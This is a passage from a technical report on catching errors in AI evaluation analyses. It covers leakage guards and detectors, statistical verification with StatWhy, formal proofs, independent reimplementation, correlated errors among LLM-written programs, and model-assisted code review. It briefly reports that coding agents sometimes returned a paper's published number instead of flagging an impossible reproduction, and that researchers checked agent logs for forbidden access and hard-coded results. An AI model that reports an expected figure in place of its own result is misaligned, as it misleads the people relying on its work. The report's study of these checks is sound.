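The distinction between `evaluate` and `assess` comes from education research, which separates feedback that helps a student improve from a final exam. `evaluate` returns `Metrics`, and `assess` returns `Evidence`. A script that writes the report could accept only `Evidence`, so that nobody publishes a validation score as the final result by mistake.

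#### The leaking program and the accepted one

The table compares Roth's example of a leaking program, which chooses between two models by their test scores, with the version the grammar accepts.

| Step | Leaking program | Accepted program | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the data | `train_test_split(X, y)` | `s = ml.split(df, target="y")` | There are three parts instead of two, and the software remembers which is which |
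| Train each model | `Model().fit(X_train, y_train)` | `ml.fit(s.train, "y", algorithm=algo)` | `fit` would reject `s.test` |
| Compare the models | `roc_auc_score(y_test, p)` | `ml.evaluate(model, s.valid)` | The comparison uses validation data, and `evaluate` would reject `s.test` |
| Retrain the winner | No such step | `best = ml.fit(s.dev, "y", algorithm="rf")` | The winner learns from the training and validation data together |
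| Get the final score | The researcher reports the higher test score | `ml.assess(best, test=s.test)` | The test data play no part in choosing the winner |

The ordinary version runs without complaint because `X_test` is a plain array, and nothing in the array marks it as test data.

A run-time guard, not a type, enforces the rule that a test set works only once. Two identical calls to `assess` have inputs of the same types, so a type checker cannot accept the first and reject the second. `split` computes a fingerprint from the contents of each part and stores it in memory. The first call to `assess` marks the test set's fingerprint as used, and any later call on the same data raises an error, even with a different model. Some languages can enforce such a rule before the program runs. In Rust, for example, a function can take ownership of a value, and the compiler then rejects any code that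 uses the value again.

#### Gaps in the guard

Roth lists five gaps, although one of them, assessing several models on the same test set, is something the guard blocks. The other four are real:

- Restarting the session clears the record of used test sets.
- Splitting the same data again with a different random seed creates a new test set with a new fingerprint, even in the same session.
- Tables with certain column types cannot be fingerprinted, and the software skips them silently.
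- A researcher can add a column before the split that contains information about the answers.

The last gap could easily affect an analysis of Model A's data. An evaluator might compute how often the model complied with each prompt, add the result as a column, and then split the responses at random. The column is computed partly from the answers for the test rows, but `fit` accepts the table because it came from `split`.

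A researcher can also rebuild the leaking program by calling `predict`, which accepts test data any number of times, and then computing the AUC from the predictions with one line of ordinary Python. The software covers only prediction from tables, so it would not help evaluators who choose among 20 sets of judge instructions. They could get similar protection from a log of test set access that records the identifier of every labelled response used in a final score. If saved to a file, the log would survive a restart. It would also catch a second split, because it tracks individual responses instead of whole test sets.

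Roth has not yet tested whether people who use the grammar make fewer mistakes. In the proposed experiment, two groups of about 25 students would write the same analysis, one with the grammar and one with the standard library scikit-learn, and an automated checker would count the leaks. Roth acknowledges that the grammar could be correct but have no practical effect.

### Finding leakage in existing code

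The grammar protects only programs written with it. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that inspects ordinary Python notebooks, which combine code with its results. The tool checks for three kinds of leakage: training data that overlap with test data, preprocessing fitted on training and test data together, and repeated use of the same test set.

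The tool first traces how each table in the notebook derives from others, then labels each step by whether it handles rows separately or combines them. Replacing missing values with a fixed number cannot carry information between rows, but computing a column's mean can. Finally, the tool finds the calls that train and score models and works backwards from them. It warns if the training data depend on a step that combined rows from both sides of the train-test split.

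Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a program that generates 200 rows of random numbers in 10,000 columns, with random labels. It selects the 25 columns that best match the labels, splits the data and trains a classifier. The classifier should be right half the time, but its measured accuracy is 76%. The tool detects this leak because the selection step combines all 200 rows before the split.

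Repeated testing is harder to recognise, since the code for scoring on validation data looks the same as the code for scoring on test data. The tool assumes that any data scored more than once are validation data, and it warns if that leaves no test data in the notebook. It can't detect repeated testing when a researcher edits one line and reruns it 20 times, because the saved notebook contains only one scoring call.

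#### How accurate the detectors are

Yang and colleagues tested the tool on 100 notebooks chosen at random from GitHub, of which it could process 94. Of its 41 warnings, 40 were correct (97.6% precision), but it found only 40 of the 59 leaks in those notebooks (67.8%). These two figures are more informative than the paper's headline accuracy of 92.9%, which covers 282 decisions, three for each notebook, because a tool that never issued a warning would have been right in 223 of those decisions (79.1%).

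One researcher labelled the notebooks by hand and consulted a second only where the labels disagreed with the tool, which led to corrections in seven notebooks. The count therefore excludes any leak that both the first researcher and the tool missed, so the tool may miss more than a third of the leaks.

| Reason for a missed leak | Number |
|---|---|
| The notebook used a library the tool does not support | 6 |
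| The tool mistook a single test case for a test set | 3 |
| The notebook saved a model to a file and loaded it again | 3 |
| The tool did not recognise that the code was scoring test data | 3 |
| The tool inferred a wrong type | 2 |
| The tool misjudged whether two tables were related | 2 |

Two of these reasons would apply to most AI evaluations. Evaluators usually save responses to a file and analyse them in another script, where the tool can no longer track the data. They also call language models through libraries the tool does not support. Unless somebody added a description of those calls, the tool would miss a loop that tries 20 sets of judge instructions on the same labelled responses.

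Yang and colleagues ran the tool on 107,603 notebooks, and it reported leakage in 29.6% of them. Only 5.5% of the notebooks used scikit-learn's pipelines, a safeguard that fits preprocessing on the training data alone if researchers use it correctly. The tool still found preprocessing leakage in 18.1% of the notebooks with pipelines. In a sample, Yang and colleagues found that researchers had often left some of the preprocessing outside the pipeline. Researchers could make the same mistake with Roth's grammar, so this finding is relevant to Roth's untested claim.

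#### The 2025 plugins

Two later tools put the same analysis into programmers' editors and offer automatic fixes. AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues (2025) wrote *LeakageDetector*, a plugin for the editor PyCharm. They tried it on 31 files from Yang and colleagues' data and surveyed eight users, but relied on the 2022 accuracy figures instead of measuring the plugin's accuracy. Truong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) moved the tool to Visual Studio Code as *LeakageDetector 2.0* and again used 31 files, this time with three users.

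The PyCharm plugin's fixes are weaker than its detection. When code scores several models on `X_test`, the plugin renames the variable to `X_test_0`, `X_test_1` and so on, and adds a note to load new data. AlOmar and colleagues suggest that users with this problem "probably just had simple naming mistakes", but the leak comes from choosing a model by its test score, whatever the variable is called. They do warn that a fix is only a skeleton for the programmer to complete.

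Version 2.0 inserts code to load a new test set and apply the same preprocessing to it. But in the paper's printed example, the last line scores the model on the unprocessed table. The preprocessing removes half the columns, so the program would probably crash. If the preprocessing only normalized the columns, both tables would have the same shape and the program would print a wrong score. Separate types for raw and processed tables would prevent this error.

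#### Running a program on labels

Drobnjaković, Subotić and Urban (2024) use abstract interpretation, which analyses a program using simplified values in place of the real data. According to Roth, their tool labels each table as training, test, full or unknown. It tracks how every operation changes these labels and reports an error if a table labelled "test" reaches a function that trains a model.

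They evaluated the tool on 2,111 notebooks from the competition site Kaggle, and 93% of its warnings were correct. This is slightly below the 97.6% for Yang and colleagues' tool, but the two evaluations used different notebooks, so the figures do not show which tool is better.

### Proving that a program uses a test correctly

Leakage detectors look for known patterns of error. In formal verification, a programmer instead writes down what the code should do, and software tries to prove that the code does this for every possible input. Most such systems build on Hoare logic, whose basic statement, $\{P\}\;C\;\{Q\}$, means that if condition $P$ holds before program $C$ runs, condition $Q$ holds afterwards.

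Kawamoto, Sato and Suenaga (2022), in *Sound and Relatively Complete Belief Hoare Logic for Statistical Hypothesis Testing Programs*, extend this logic to statistics. For a t-test, which checks whether a population's mean differs from a given value, the statement is roughly

$$\{\,y \leadsto N(\mu,\sigma^2)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{P}\varphi\;\wedge\;\kappa_\emptyset\,\}\;\;C\;\;\{\,\mathbf{K}^{\le 0.05}\varphi\,\}$$

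The precondition requires that the data $y$ come from a normally distributed population, that the analyst thinks the claim $\varphi$ may be true, and that nobody has run an earlier test. If the test is significant, the analyst may hold a "statistical belief" in $\varphi$ with a p-value of at most 0.05. In this logic, holding that belief means knowing that the claim holds, the sample was unrepresentative by chance, or the population does not meet the test's requirements, with at least one of these being true.

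*StatWhy* (Kawamoto, Kobayashi and Suenaga, 2024) turns the logic into a tool for checking OCaml programs. Every function that runs a statistical test has preconditions, which the tool must prove at each call before it accepts the program. If a programmer calls the t-test without stating that the population is normal, the proof fails and the tool shows the missing condition. The programmer then has to add the assumption or choose another test. StatWhy also checks that the choice of a paired or unpaired test, and of a one-sided or two-sided test, matches the stated assumptions.

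#### A p-hacking program that fails

P-hacking means running several tests and reporting only the favourable ones. Suppose evaluators want to show that a model's average harm score differs from 1.0. They test the claim on two datasets and report the smaller p-value. In simplified notation, the program is:

```ocaml
let p1 = ttest first_dataset in     (* 0.04 *)
let p2 = ttest second_dataset in    (* 0.30 *)
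min p1 p2
(*@ requires  no earlier tests
    ensures   the result is the p-value for the claim, given all tests run *)
```

StatWhy starts with an empty record of tests, as the `requires` line states, and each call to `ttest` adds an entry. At the end, it has to prove that the result is the p-value that follows from the whole record. With two tests of the same claim, its rules give only an upper limit on the p-value of $p_1 + p_2$, here 0.34. It cannot prove that the p-value is 0.04, so verification fails. If the evaluators return `p1 + p2` and state that the p-value is at most this sum, the program passes.

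The tool analyzes the symbols $p_1$ and $p_2$ without using their values, so it rejects the first program whatever the data are. If the true average is 1.0 and the datasets are independent, the smaller of the two p-values falls below 0.05 almost 10% of the time.

On a laptop, StatWhy verified programs with two to ten hypotheses in about nine seconds each. Verifying a comparison of seven groups, which involves 21 pairs, took about 16 seconds. StatWhy does not yet support Python, confidence intervals or methods that control the false discovery rate, such as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

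#### Assumptions the tool accepts on trust

StatWhy cannot check whether the programmer's assumptions are true. Like any check on the saved code, it misses tests that someone ran and deleted, because the remaining code can still include a statement that there were no earlier tests. The condition on the data also includes independent sampling, but StatWhy would accept a programmer's statement that Model A's 1,000 responses were sampled independently, even though they come from only 200 prompts. The tool also assumes that the function computing each test is correct.

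Even the rules for combining tests may be wrong. Suppose evaluators claim that Models A and B differ on both chemical and biological prompts, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.60 respectively. Kawamoto and colleagues put the p-value for this kind of claim at no more than the smaller of the two, so StatWhy's rules would support the claim at 0.001, even though the biological results provide almost no evidence of a difference. The standard method uses the larger value, 0.60. StatWhy's rule would be valid if the models had to differ in both categories or neither, but they may differ in just one. A program that makes this mistake would pass verification because the mistake is in the rules StatWhy checks it against.

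### What cheaper proofs can guarantee

Until recently, formal verification took too much work for most projects. The verified operating system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years, a figure cited in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). That report describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines, which is about 1.5 million per library.

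Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing proofs because it does no harm if they write nonsense. A small program called a proof checker rejects every invalid proof, and the model tries again, so nobody has to read the proofs. People still have to read the specification, since the checker can't tell whether it describes what they want.

The specification in Anthropic's project was narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs built from the libraries exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes in a model of one type of processor and operating system. They are valuable for security, but code with a silent error, such as counting Model A's failed calls as refusals, could satisfy the same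 specification.

Evaluators would need a specification of the result itself. For a compliance rate, it could state that for every table with $c$ compliances, $r$ refusals and any number of failed calls,

$$\text{rate} = \frac{c}{c+r} \quad \text{if } c+r>0, \text{ and undefined otherwise.}$$

A proof that a function meets its specification would cover every possible input table, including ones that no test contains. Statistical functions that many evaluations share are good candidates. For example, one could prove that a function for Holm's procedure never gives a smaller adjusted p-value to a result with a larger raw p-value. METR's code maximised a penalised likelihood, so an attempt to prove that it maximised the likelihood alone could have exposed the penalty.

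The code around the verified part can still fail. *log who watches the watchers* (kirancodes) gives the example of lean-zip, a program for compressed files with proofs that its compression and decompression are correct. Nobody had verified the code that reads the archive's headers, and a 156-byte file with a declared size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash. In an evaluation, the equivalent weak point is the parser or scorer. Programmers could prove that a parser returns only valid option letters, but they cannot prove that a judge model recognises compliance, because "gives usable help with the request" has no mathematical definition.

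A proof shows that code meets its specification, but not that the specification defines the right estimand. Code that correctly implements the formula above returns 22.2% for Model A. The proof would still be valid if a content filter had blocked the failed calls and the correct value were 20%.

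## Reimplementing the analysis independently

Evaluators will rarely write a formal proof, but they can ask a second person to reimplement the analysis from the specification. If one program counts Model A's failed calls as refusals and the other leaves them out, the compliance rates will be 20% and 22.2%, and the evaluators have to explain the difference. Agreement between the programs is reassuring only if the second programmer is unlikely to repeat the first programmer's mistakes.

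### The procedure

The evaluators first freeze the specification and the raw data, so nobody changes either without telling both authors. The raw data should be the stored responses, including failed calls. If the second author starts from a table the first program has cleaned, any bug in the cleaning will affect both results.

The second author then writes the analysis without seeing the first author's code or results. Hiding the results matters too. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents on the data and code of 54 papers. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing. Both agents always recognised this when they did not have the paper. When they did have it, Claude Code recognised it only 63.3% of the time and Codex 90.0%, because they tended to return the published number instead.

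*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) enforced the separation in software. A language model extracted a description of the methods from each paper and blanked every number in the results tables. The agent that rewrote the analysis could use only the description, the empty tables and the data. The researchers then searched the agent's logs for access to forbidden files and web pages, and checked its code for hard-coded results.

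Next, researchers compare the two programs' outputs row by row, before they look at totals. Both programs can report 200 compliances and still differ on 30 responses, if each counts 15 that the other does not. Researchers should compare the extracted answers first, then the verdicts, the exclusions, the averages for each prompt and finally the rate, because the first step that differs contains the cause. If a judge model gives the verdicts, both programs should read the same stored verdicts. Otherwise the judge's variation between runs will produce differences unrelated to the code.

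Finally, they classify each difference:

| Kind | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | One program counts network errors as refusals, although the specification treats them as missing | Fix the program and add the case to its tests |
| Ambiguity | The specification says "average compliance rate", and one author averages over responses, the other over prompts | Amend the specification and rerun both programs |
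| Defensible choice | The specification leaves the type of confidence interval open, and the authors choose different ones | Report both, or pick one and give the reason |

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) has a rule against adjusting the second program until it matches the original result. When an agent's estimate differs from the published one by more than 10% and by more than half a unit of the last printed decimal, a second agent checks the data and code for errors, but it may not search for other specifications that come closer to the published number. Evaluators need a tolerance like this only for bootstraps and fitted curves, because counts from the same stored responses should match exactly.

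### Double programming in clinical trials

Statisticians who analyse clinical trials call independent reimplementation double programming. *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming* (Gamble, Lewis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed academic trials units in the UK, and 24 of the 31 that responded used double programming. Most of the 24 applied it mainly to the trial's primary outcome. Ten units reviewed code, and two had another statistician rerun the existing program. The UK regulator does not require double programming but lists it among six acceptable methods. Another of the six combines code review with detailed checks of the output against the raw data.

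*Next Generation QC Workflow Optimization*, a paper by Finnemeyer and Phares for an industry working group, says programmers often consider double programming better than code review. But double programming takes two people to produce one result, and the second programmer usually checks against the first one's output. At worst, the second programmer reverse-engineers the first result and copies its errors. The paper recommends saving full double programming for outputs where an error is both likely and serious.

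There is little evidence on how many errors independent reimplementation catches. Zheng, in *Probability of Undetectable Error in Independent Dual Programming Validation*, found no research on its reliability and proposed a mathematical model instead. The model divides an analysis into small steps, and an error goes unnoticed if both programmers make one at the same step. If there are 1,000 steps and each programmer independently gets 2% of them wrong, then on average about 39 steps will have an error from only one programmer, which the comparison reveals, and 0.4 steps will have errors from both.

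Zheng suggests using the number of discrepancies to estimate how many errors the comparison missed. That only works if the errors really are independent.

### What correlation does to agreement

If each of two programs is wrong with probability $p$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the chance that both are wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two programs are each wrong 10% of the time, the probability that both are wrong is 1% if their errors are independent and $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 5.5\%$ if the correlation is 0.5. The last column of the table assumes that two wrong programs always give the same wrong answer. In practice their wrong answers may differ, and comparing them then still reveals an error.

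| Correlation | Both wrong | Only one wrong | Chance that a matching result is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 13.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0% |

As the correlation rises, the programs disagree less often, so the comparison looks more reassuring even though it misses more errors. In the example with 1,000 steps, a correlation of 0.5 would produce about 20 discrepancies instead of 39, and about 10 missed errors instead of 0.4. Someone who applied Zheng's formula to the 20 discrepancies would conclude that the programmers made fewer errors and would estimate 0.1 missed errors, which is too low by a factor of 100.

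### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of independence comes from research on N-version programming, which runs several versions of a program side by side and uses the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of a program that decided from radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every version had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million random inputs.

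Knight and Leveson found that the programs were individually very reliable, but that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would if failures were independent. Supporters of N-version programming objected. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson stressed that they had tested only whether failures were statistically independent. They had not shown that extra versions are useless.

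*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Using 23 models and three programming languages, the agents wrote 69 programs from the original specification, and 48 of them passed the 200 tests. Of those 48, 27 never failed on the million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

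Most of the shared failures came from the part of the program that decides whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), the smallest circle has a radius of 1, while the one through all three has a radius of 5.05. The specification was clear about this but ambiguous about how to measure an angle, which caused a smaller group of failures.

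The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Comparing the programs in such a pair would probably reveal nothing. Using different agent systems hardly helped, since the failures were identical in 55% of pairs from different systems and 65% of pairs from the same system.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Nearly a third of the groups failed, typically on about 416 inputs, because two of their three programs shared a fault.

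### Whether different language models make the same mistakes

The main objection to writing a second version of an analysis used to be its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N independent versions cost around N times as much as one, but that language models have made them far cheaper. An evaluator might therefore have one model write the analysis and another reimplement it.

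*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classified 86,726 faulty programs from seven models and found that the types of error differed strongly between models and between programming languages. But these programs had failed to compile or had crashed, so the results provide little evidence about silent errors.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, looked at programs that ran but gave some wrong answers. Twelve models solved 224 contest-style problems in five languages. On an average problem, 66% of the pairs of programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain, and this rose to 72% on edge cases such as the largest allowed input. The researchers then simulated majority votes among five programs:

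| How the five programs differed | Share of the possible gain from voting |
|---|---|
| All from one model | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% |
| All from one type of prompt | 42% |
| From at least two types of prompt | 44% |

Telling the same model to be unconventional or to reason step by step achieves very little of the improvement that voting would bring if failures were independent, while changing the model helps somewhat. Several of the twelve models were small or old, and the researchers had dropped problems that most programs solved, so current models may share fewer mistakes on routine analysis code. However, evaluators rarely write specifications as precise as those of contest problems.

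*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends running any data analysis with models from at least two providers. In Gringras's study, Claude Opus 4.6 built most of the pipeline and was also one of the six models tested, so Gringras asks an independent team to repeat the study with a pipeline built by a different model.

### AI agents that reproduce published analyses

Rerunning the original code is much easier than rewriting it. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents the original code and data, without the papers, Claude Code got 93.4% of 221 results right and Codex got 62.1%. A rerun like this shows that the code produces the published number, but it also reproduces any silent error in the code.

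Kohler and colleagues tested agents on the harder task, using 48 papers whose results human teams had already reproduced. Given only the methods and data, the agents got the sign of a coefficient right in 75 to 91% of cases, depending on the model and the software around it. Guessing "positive" every time would have been right in 68% of cases. For the best agent, more than 80% of the coefficients fell within 1.96 standard errors of the published value.

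Much of the disagreement came from gaps in the papers' descriptions. One paper did not specify which code in its data stood for Democrats. One agent assumed 100 and another correctly assumed 200. A lucky guess hides the gap, so whoever reimplements the analysis should list every assumption, including those that turn out to be correct.

A language model tried to trace the causes of the differences, and people then checked a sample. They confirmed 49 of 53 differences as meaningful, but agreed with the model's explanation for only 33 of those 49 and were unsure about ten more. Evaluators can use a model to find differences, but a person should decide which program is wrong.

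Other studies also find that written methods leave many analysis choices unspecified. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) had two agents try to reproduce 72 coefficients from one paper. Given only the methods, one agent matched the sign and significance of 69% of the coefficients and the other matched 78%. They recovered the exact estimates only when they had the code. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) classified why agents had failed to reproduce 420 claims from 20 papers. Data problems explained 251, vague descriptions 47 and the agents' own errors 48.

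A single run is also a weak check. When Kohler and colleagues had the same agents repeat their work on 20 papers, 25 to 32% of the comparisons between runs differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error.

### An outside reanalysis of METR's data

METR publishes much of the data behind its time horizons, so outsiders can recompute them. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted this data with a Bayesian model that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. It estimated that the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's figure. But the four growth curves it tried fitted the data about equally well and gave very different forecasts. On average, the horizon reaches 125 years in 2032 under a steady exponential trend and in 2029 under an accelerating one.

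The 80% horizons differed much more. METR had reported about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reanalysis gave 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, and 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task of a given length. The second figure is lower because very hard tasks reduce the average success rate more than very easy ones raise it.

The author had written that METR's figure describes tasks of average difficulty. In the comments, a METR researcher replied that METR fits its curve to all tasks of each length, so its figure is closer to the random-task definition. The author conceded the error. A statistician who works with METR had also built a Bayesian model with the random-task definition and, for recent models, got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

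The statistician suspected that the gap between the two Bayesian models came from noise in the task lengths. METR had estimated the length of some tasks because nobody had timed a person doing them. The statistician recalled that only about 60% of such estimates were within a factor of three of measured times. The reanalysis treated this noise as real variation in difficulty, which shortens the random-task horizon. Nobody in the discussion traced any of the differences to a coding bug.

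Reanalyzing data with a different model is a poor way to find bugs, because the change of model can explain almost any difference in results. If a second programmer had instead implemented METR's published formula and run it on the same data, the difference in horizons could have exposed the penalty in METR's code, because the model would have been the same.

### What reproduction projects found

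*Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) reports on six experiments that the ReproHum project prepared to repeat, in which people had rated computer-generated text. All six had flaws. Two had coding errors, three inappropriately excluded participants or ratings, and two reported wrong numbers. The sample is small, and only 13% of the authors the project contacted were able and willing to supply the necessary information, but Thomson and colleagues see no reason to think the other experiments had fewer flaws.

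One program read a file in which each row recorded a factual error that an annotator had found. It stored the errors by text and sentence, so a second error in the same sentence overwrote the first. In the paper's illustration, this reduces the count from four errors to three. A second program that counted the rows would have returned four.

The team found another flaw when they tried to recreate a paper's figures from the raw ratings and got different results. The original researchers had dropped every rating more than one median absolute deviation from the median, where the usual cut-off is three. This removed so many ratings that the annotators seemed to agree far more than they did. Thomson and colleagues illustrate the rule with the ratings 2, 2, 0 and 1, but they give the median absolute deviation as 0.75, which is the mean absolute deviation. The correct value is 0.5. The error doesn't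 change which ratings the rule drops, but recalculating that one row is enough to find it.

In *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, Reiter describes a case where two systems had identical scores, which led the team to find a bug in the code that prepared the systems' outputs for evaluation.

The nearest equivalent in AI safety is inspect_evals, a public collection of evaluations. Its contributors rewrite published evaluations and compare the scores with the originals. Abbas and colleagues list buggy reference implementations among the obstacles, so a mismatch may come from a bug in the original. Volunteers also work in pairs and check each other's versions on part of the data.

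Cost limits these checks, because contributors who cannot afford the full dataset often run a random subset, spending at most $100 or using 10 to 20% of the data. Suppose the original score is 70%, the subset has 100 questions, and the new score must be within five percentage points of the original. The standard error of the new score is 4.6 points, so a correct reimplementation would fail about 28% of the time, and one with a bug that adds five points would pass about half the time.

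This noise comes from calling the model again on a small sample. If the original researchers have published their raw responses, contributors can run the new scorer on those and compare verdicts one by one. The two scorers should agree on every response, and the check takes almost no compute unless the scorer is a judge model.

### Disagreement without a bug

In a many-analyst study, several teams test the same hypothesis on the same data, and each chooses its own methods. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) cites seven such studies in which human teams regularly reached conflicting conclusions. It then repeats the exercise with AI agents, all given the same estimand. The agents' conclusions also often conflicted, and changing the model or the persona in the prompt shifted the results, even among analyses that a judge model had approved.

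*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large US index fund, and their results varied about as much as those of human teams. The agents all used the same product, so the variation did not require different models. The results differed because the hypotheses left many choices open, such as how to measure market quality.

An independent reimplementation is meant to leave as few choices open as possible, so that a difference points to a bug or a gap in the specification. When the two programs disagree, the authors can change one choice at a time in one program until both use the same rules. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* has its agents test choices this way, after confirming that the baseline analysis is correct. If the results match once the rules are the same, the difference came from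 a choice, which the authors can report. If they still differ, the cause is probably a bug.

### Errors that both versions inherit

Two programs that correctly implement a wrong specification will produce the same wrong answer. Every programmer who followed Gringras's original plan perfectly would have reported scores on factual questions as sycophancy results. Finnemeyer and Phares warn of the same problem in trials, where both programmers work from the same analysis plan and may misread it in the same way.

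Two independent programs can also make the same error when they read the same raw data. Both would have missed that Gringras's agent frameworks had left out BBQ's "unknown" option, and both would have attributed the grader's actions in HAL's transcripts to the agent.

The second author can catch some of these faults by starting earlier in the pipeline. Rebuilding the prompts from the original dataset requires no model calls, and comparing them with the stored prompts would have exposed the missing option in the first BBQ question. To test the specification, both authors can work out the result for ten real records by hand before either writes any code. If their answers differ, the specification is ambiguous.

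## Reviewing analysis code with language models

A language model can review an analysis script in minutes, so evaluators can check every version of their code this way. But a person has to find out which of the reported bugs are real, and that takes much longer than running the model.

### Four set-ups

| Set-up | What the model gets | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General review | The code and a request to find errors | Mistakes that are visible in the code itself | The model has to guess what the code is meant to do |
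| Linter | The code and one yes-or-no question for each known fault | Common faults, such as leakage | It misses any fault that has no question |
| Comparison | The code and a paper or specification | Code that departs from the stated method | It misses errors in the stated method |
| Rerun | The code, the data and a computer to run them on | Published numbers that the code does not produce | A rerun repeats any silent error |

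*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check a benchmark's task descriptions, scoring scripts and other files against each other, at a cost of less than $15 for 50 bioinformatics tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar audit on 168 benchmarks. Removing the tasks it flagged raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming agents. That rise is weak evidence that the flags were right, because removing tasks that were merely hard would also raise the average. The researchers also used expert review and independent bug reports, which are better evidence.

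The rerun system in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) writes code, runs it, and sends any mismatch with the published output back to the model so it can revise the code. If the published number is wrong, the system could reproduce the error. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which AI-led teams were substantially worse at finding coding and data errors.

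### One question per known fault

*scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a linter that uses 66 questions to check scientific Python code for faults. A large model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes each question from the documentation of the relevant software library, along with at least three test scripts that contain the fault and three that don't. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then answers the questions about a user's code. It runs on the user's machine and takes one to two and a half minutes per file.

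The question for one pattern is whether the code computes preprocessing statistics, such as a mean, from data that include test rows. The question has exceptions, including one for code with a comment saying that this is intentional. That exception prevents some false alarms, but it also exempts code with real leakage if the programmer misunderstood leakage and wrote such a comment.

Samsonau tested the linter in several ways. Besides precision, the table gives recall, the share of real faults that the linter reports.

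| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50 generated scripts with 148 planted bugs | 58% | 85% |
| Hand-labelled notebooks, preprocessing leakage | 65% | 100% |
| Hand-labelled notebooks, repeated use of a test set | 80% | 18% |
| Code from 38 papers, used to improve the questions | 62% | Not measured |
| Code from 17 other papers | 54% | Not measured |

Accuracy was 97.7% on the patterns' own test scripts, so short, clean examples are a poor guide to performance on real code. The notebooks come from Yang and colleagues, who built a conventional leakage detector. Samsonau acknowledges that such detectors are currently more precise for the kinds of leakage they target, so they are the better first choice for those kinds.

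Precision on the 17 new papers varied widely by category, from 67% for reproducibility faults and 62% for code that runs a trained model (inference) to 25% for slow code and 11% for code that trains a model. On the first set of papers, precision was also low for the reports that Samsonau rated critical, such as those of leakage, with only 5 of 21 correct.

The linter found at least one verified bug in 12 of the 17 papers (71%, with a 95% interval of 47% to 87%). "Verified" means that another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the report valid, and no person checked it. Some of the linter's patterns concern slow loops or files that fail to load on certain computers, which don't make a published number wrong. More relevantly, the linter found a speech-synthesis program that accepts a random seed but never uses it, so two runs with the same seed split the data differently.

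Samsonau improved the questions over three rounds by studying the false alarms, which fell from 408 to 45. But valid reports also fell, from 116 to 85, so the more precise linter missed more than a quarter of the faults that the first version had found.

### Comparing the stated method with the code

METR's description of its time horizons did not mention the penalty in its code, and a reviewer who read both could have noticed the omission. In *SCICOQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) measured how often language models find such mismatches between papers and code. They started from 10,636 issues posted on 1,890 code repositories and from 171 papers reporting attempts to reproduce earlier work. Language models selected candidates, and the researchers filtered them by hand. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked those that remained, which left 92 real discrepancies from 72 papers. GPT-5 created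 another 543 by altering the code for 204 papers.

In one real example, a paper defines a model's confidence on a question as the share of its sampled answers that are correct. But the code takes the maximum of the answers' correctness scores instead of the average, so a model with one correct answer out of ten gets a confidence of 1 instead of 0.1.

The table gives the recall of the eight best models out of 22.

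| Model | Real discrepancies | Real, without the paper | Synthetic discrepancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7% | 25.0% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.7% | 23.9% | 64.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 42.4% | 17.4% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 29.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 41.3% | 22.8% | 44.0% |
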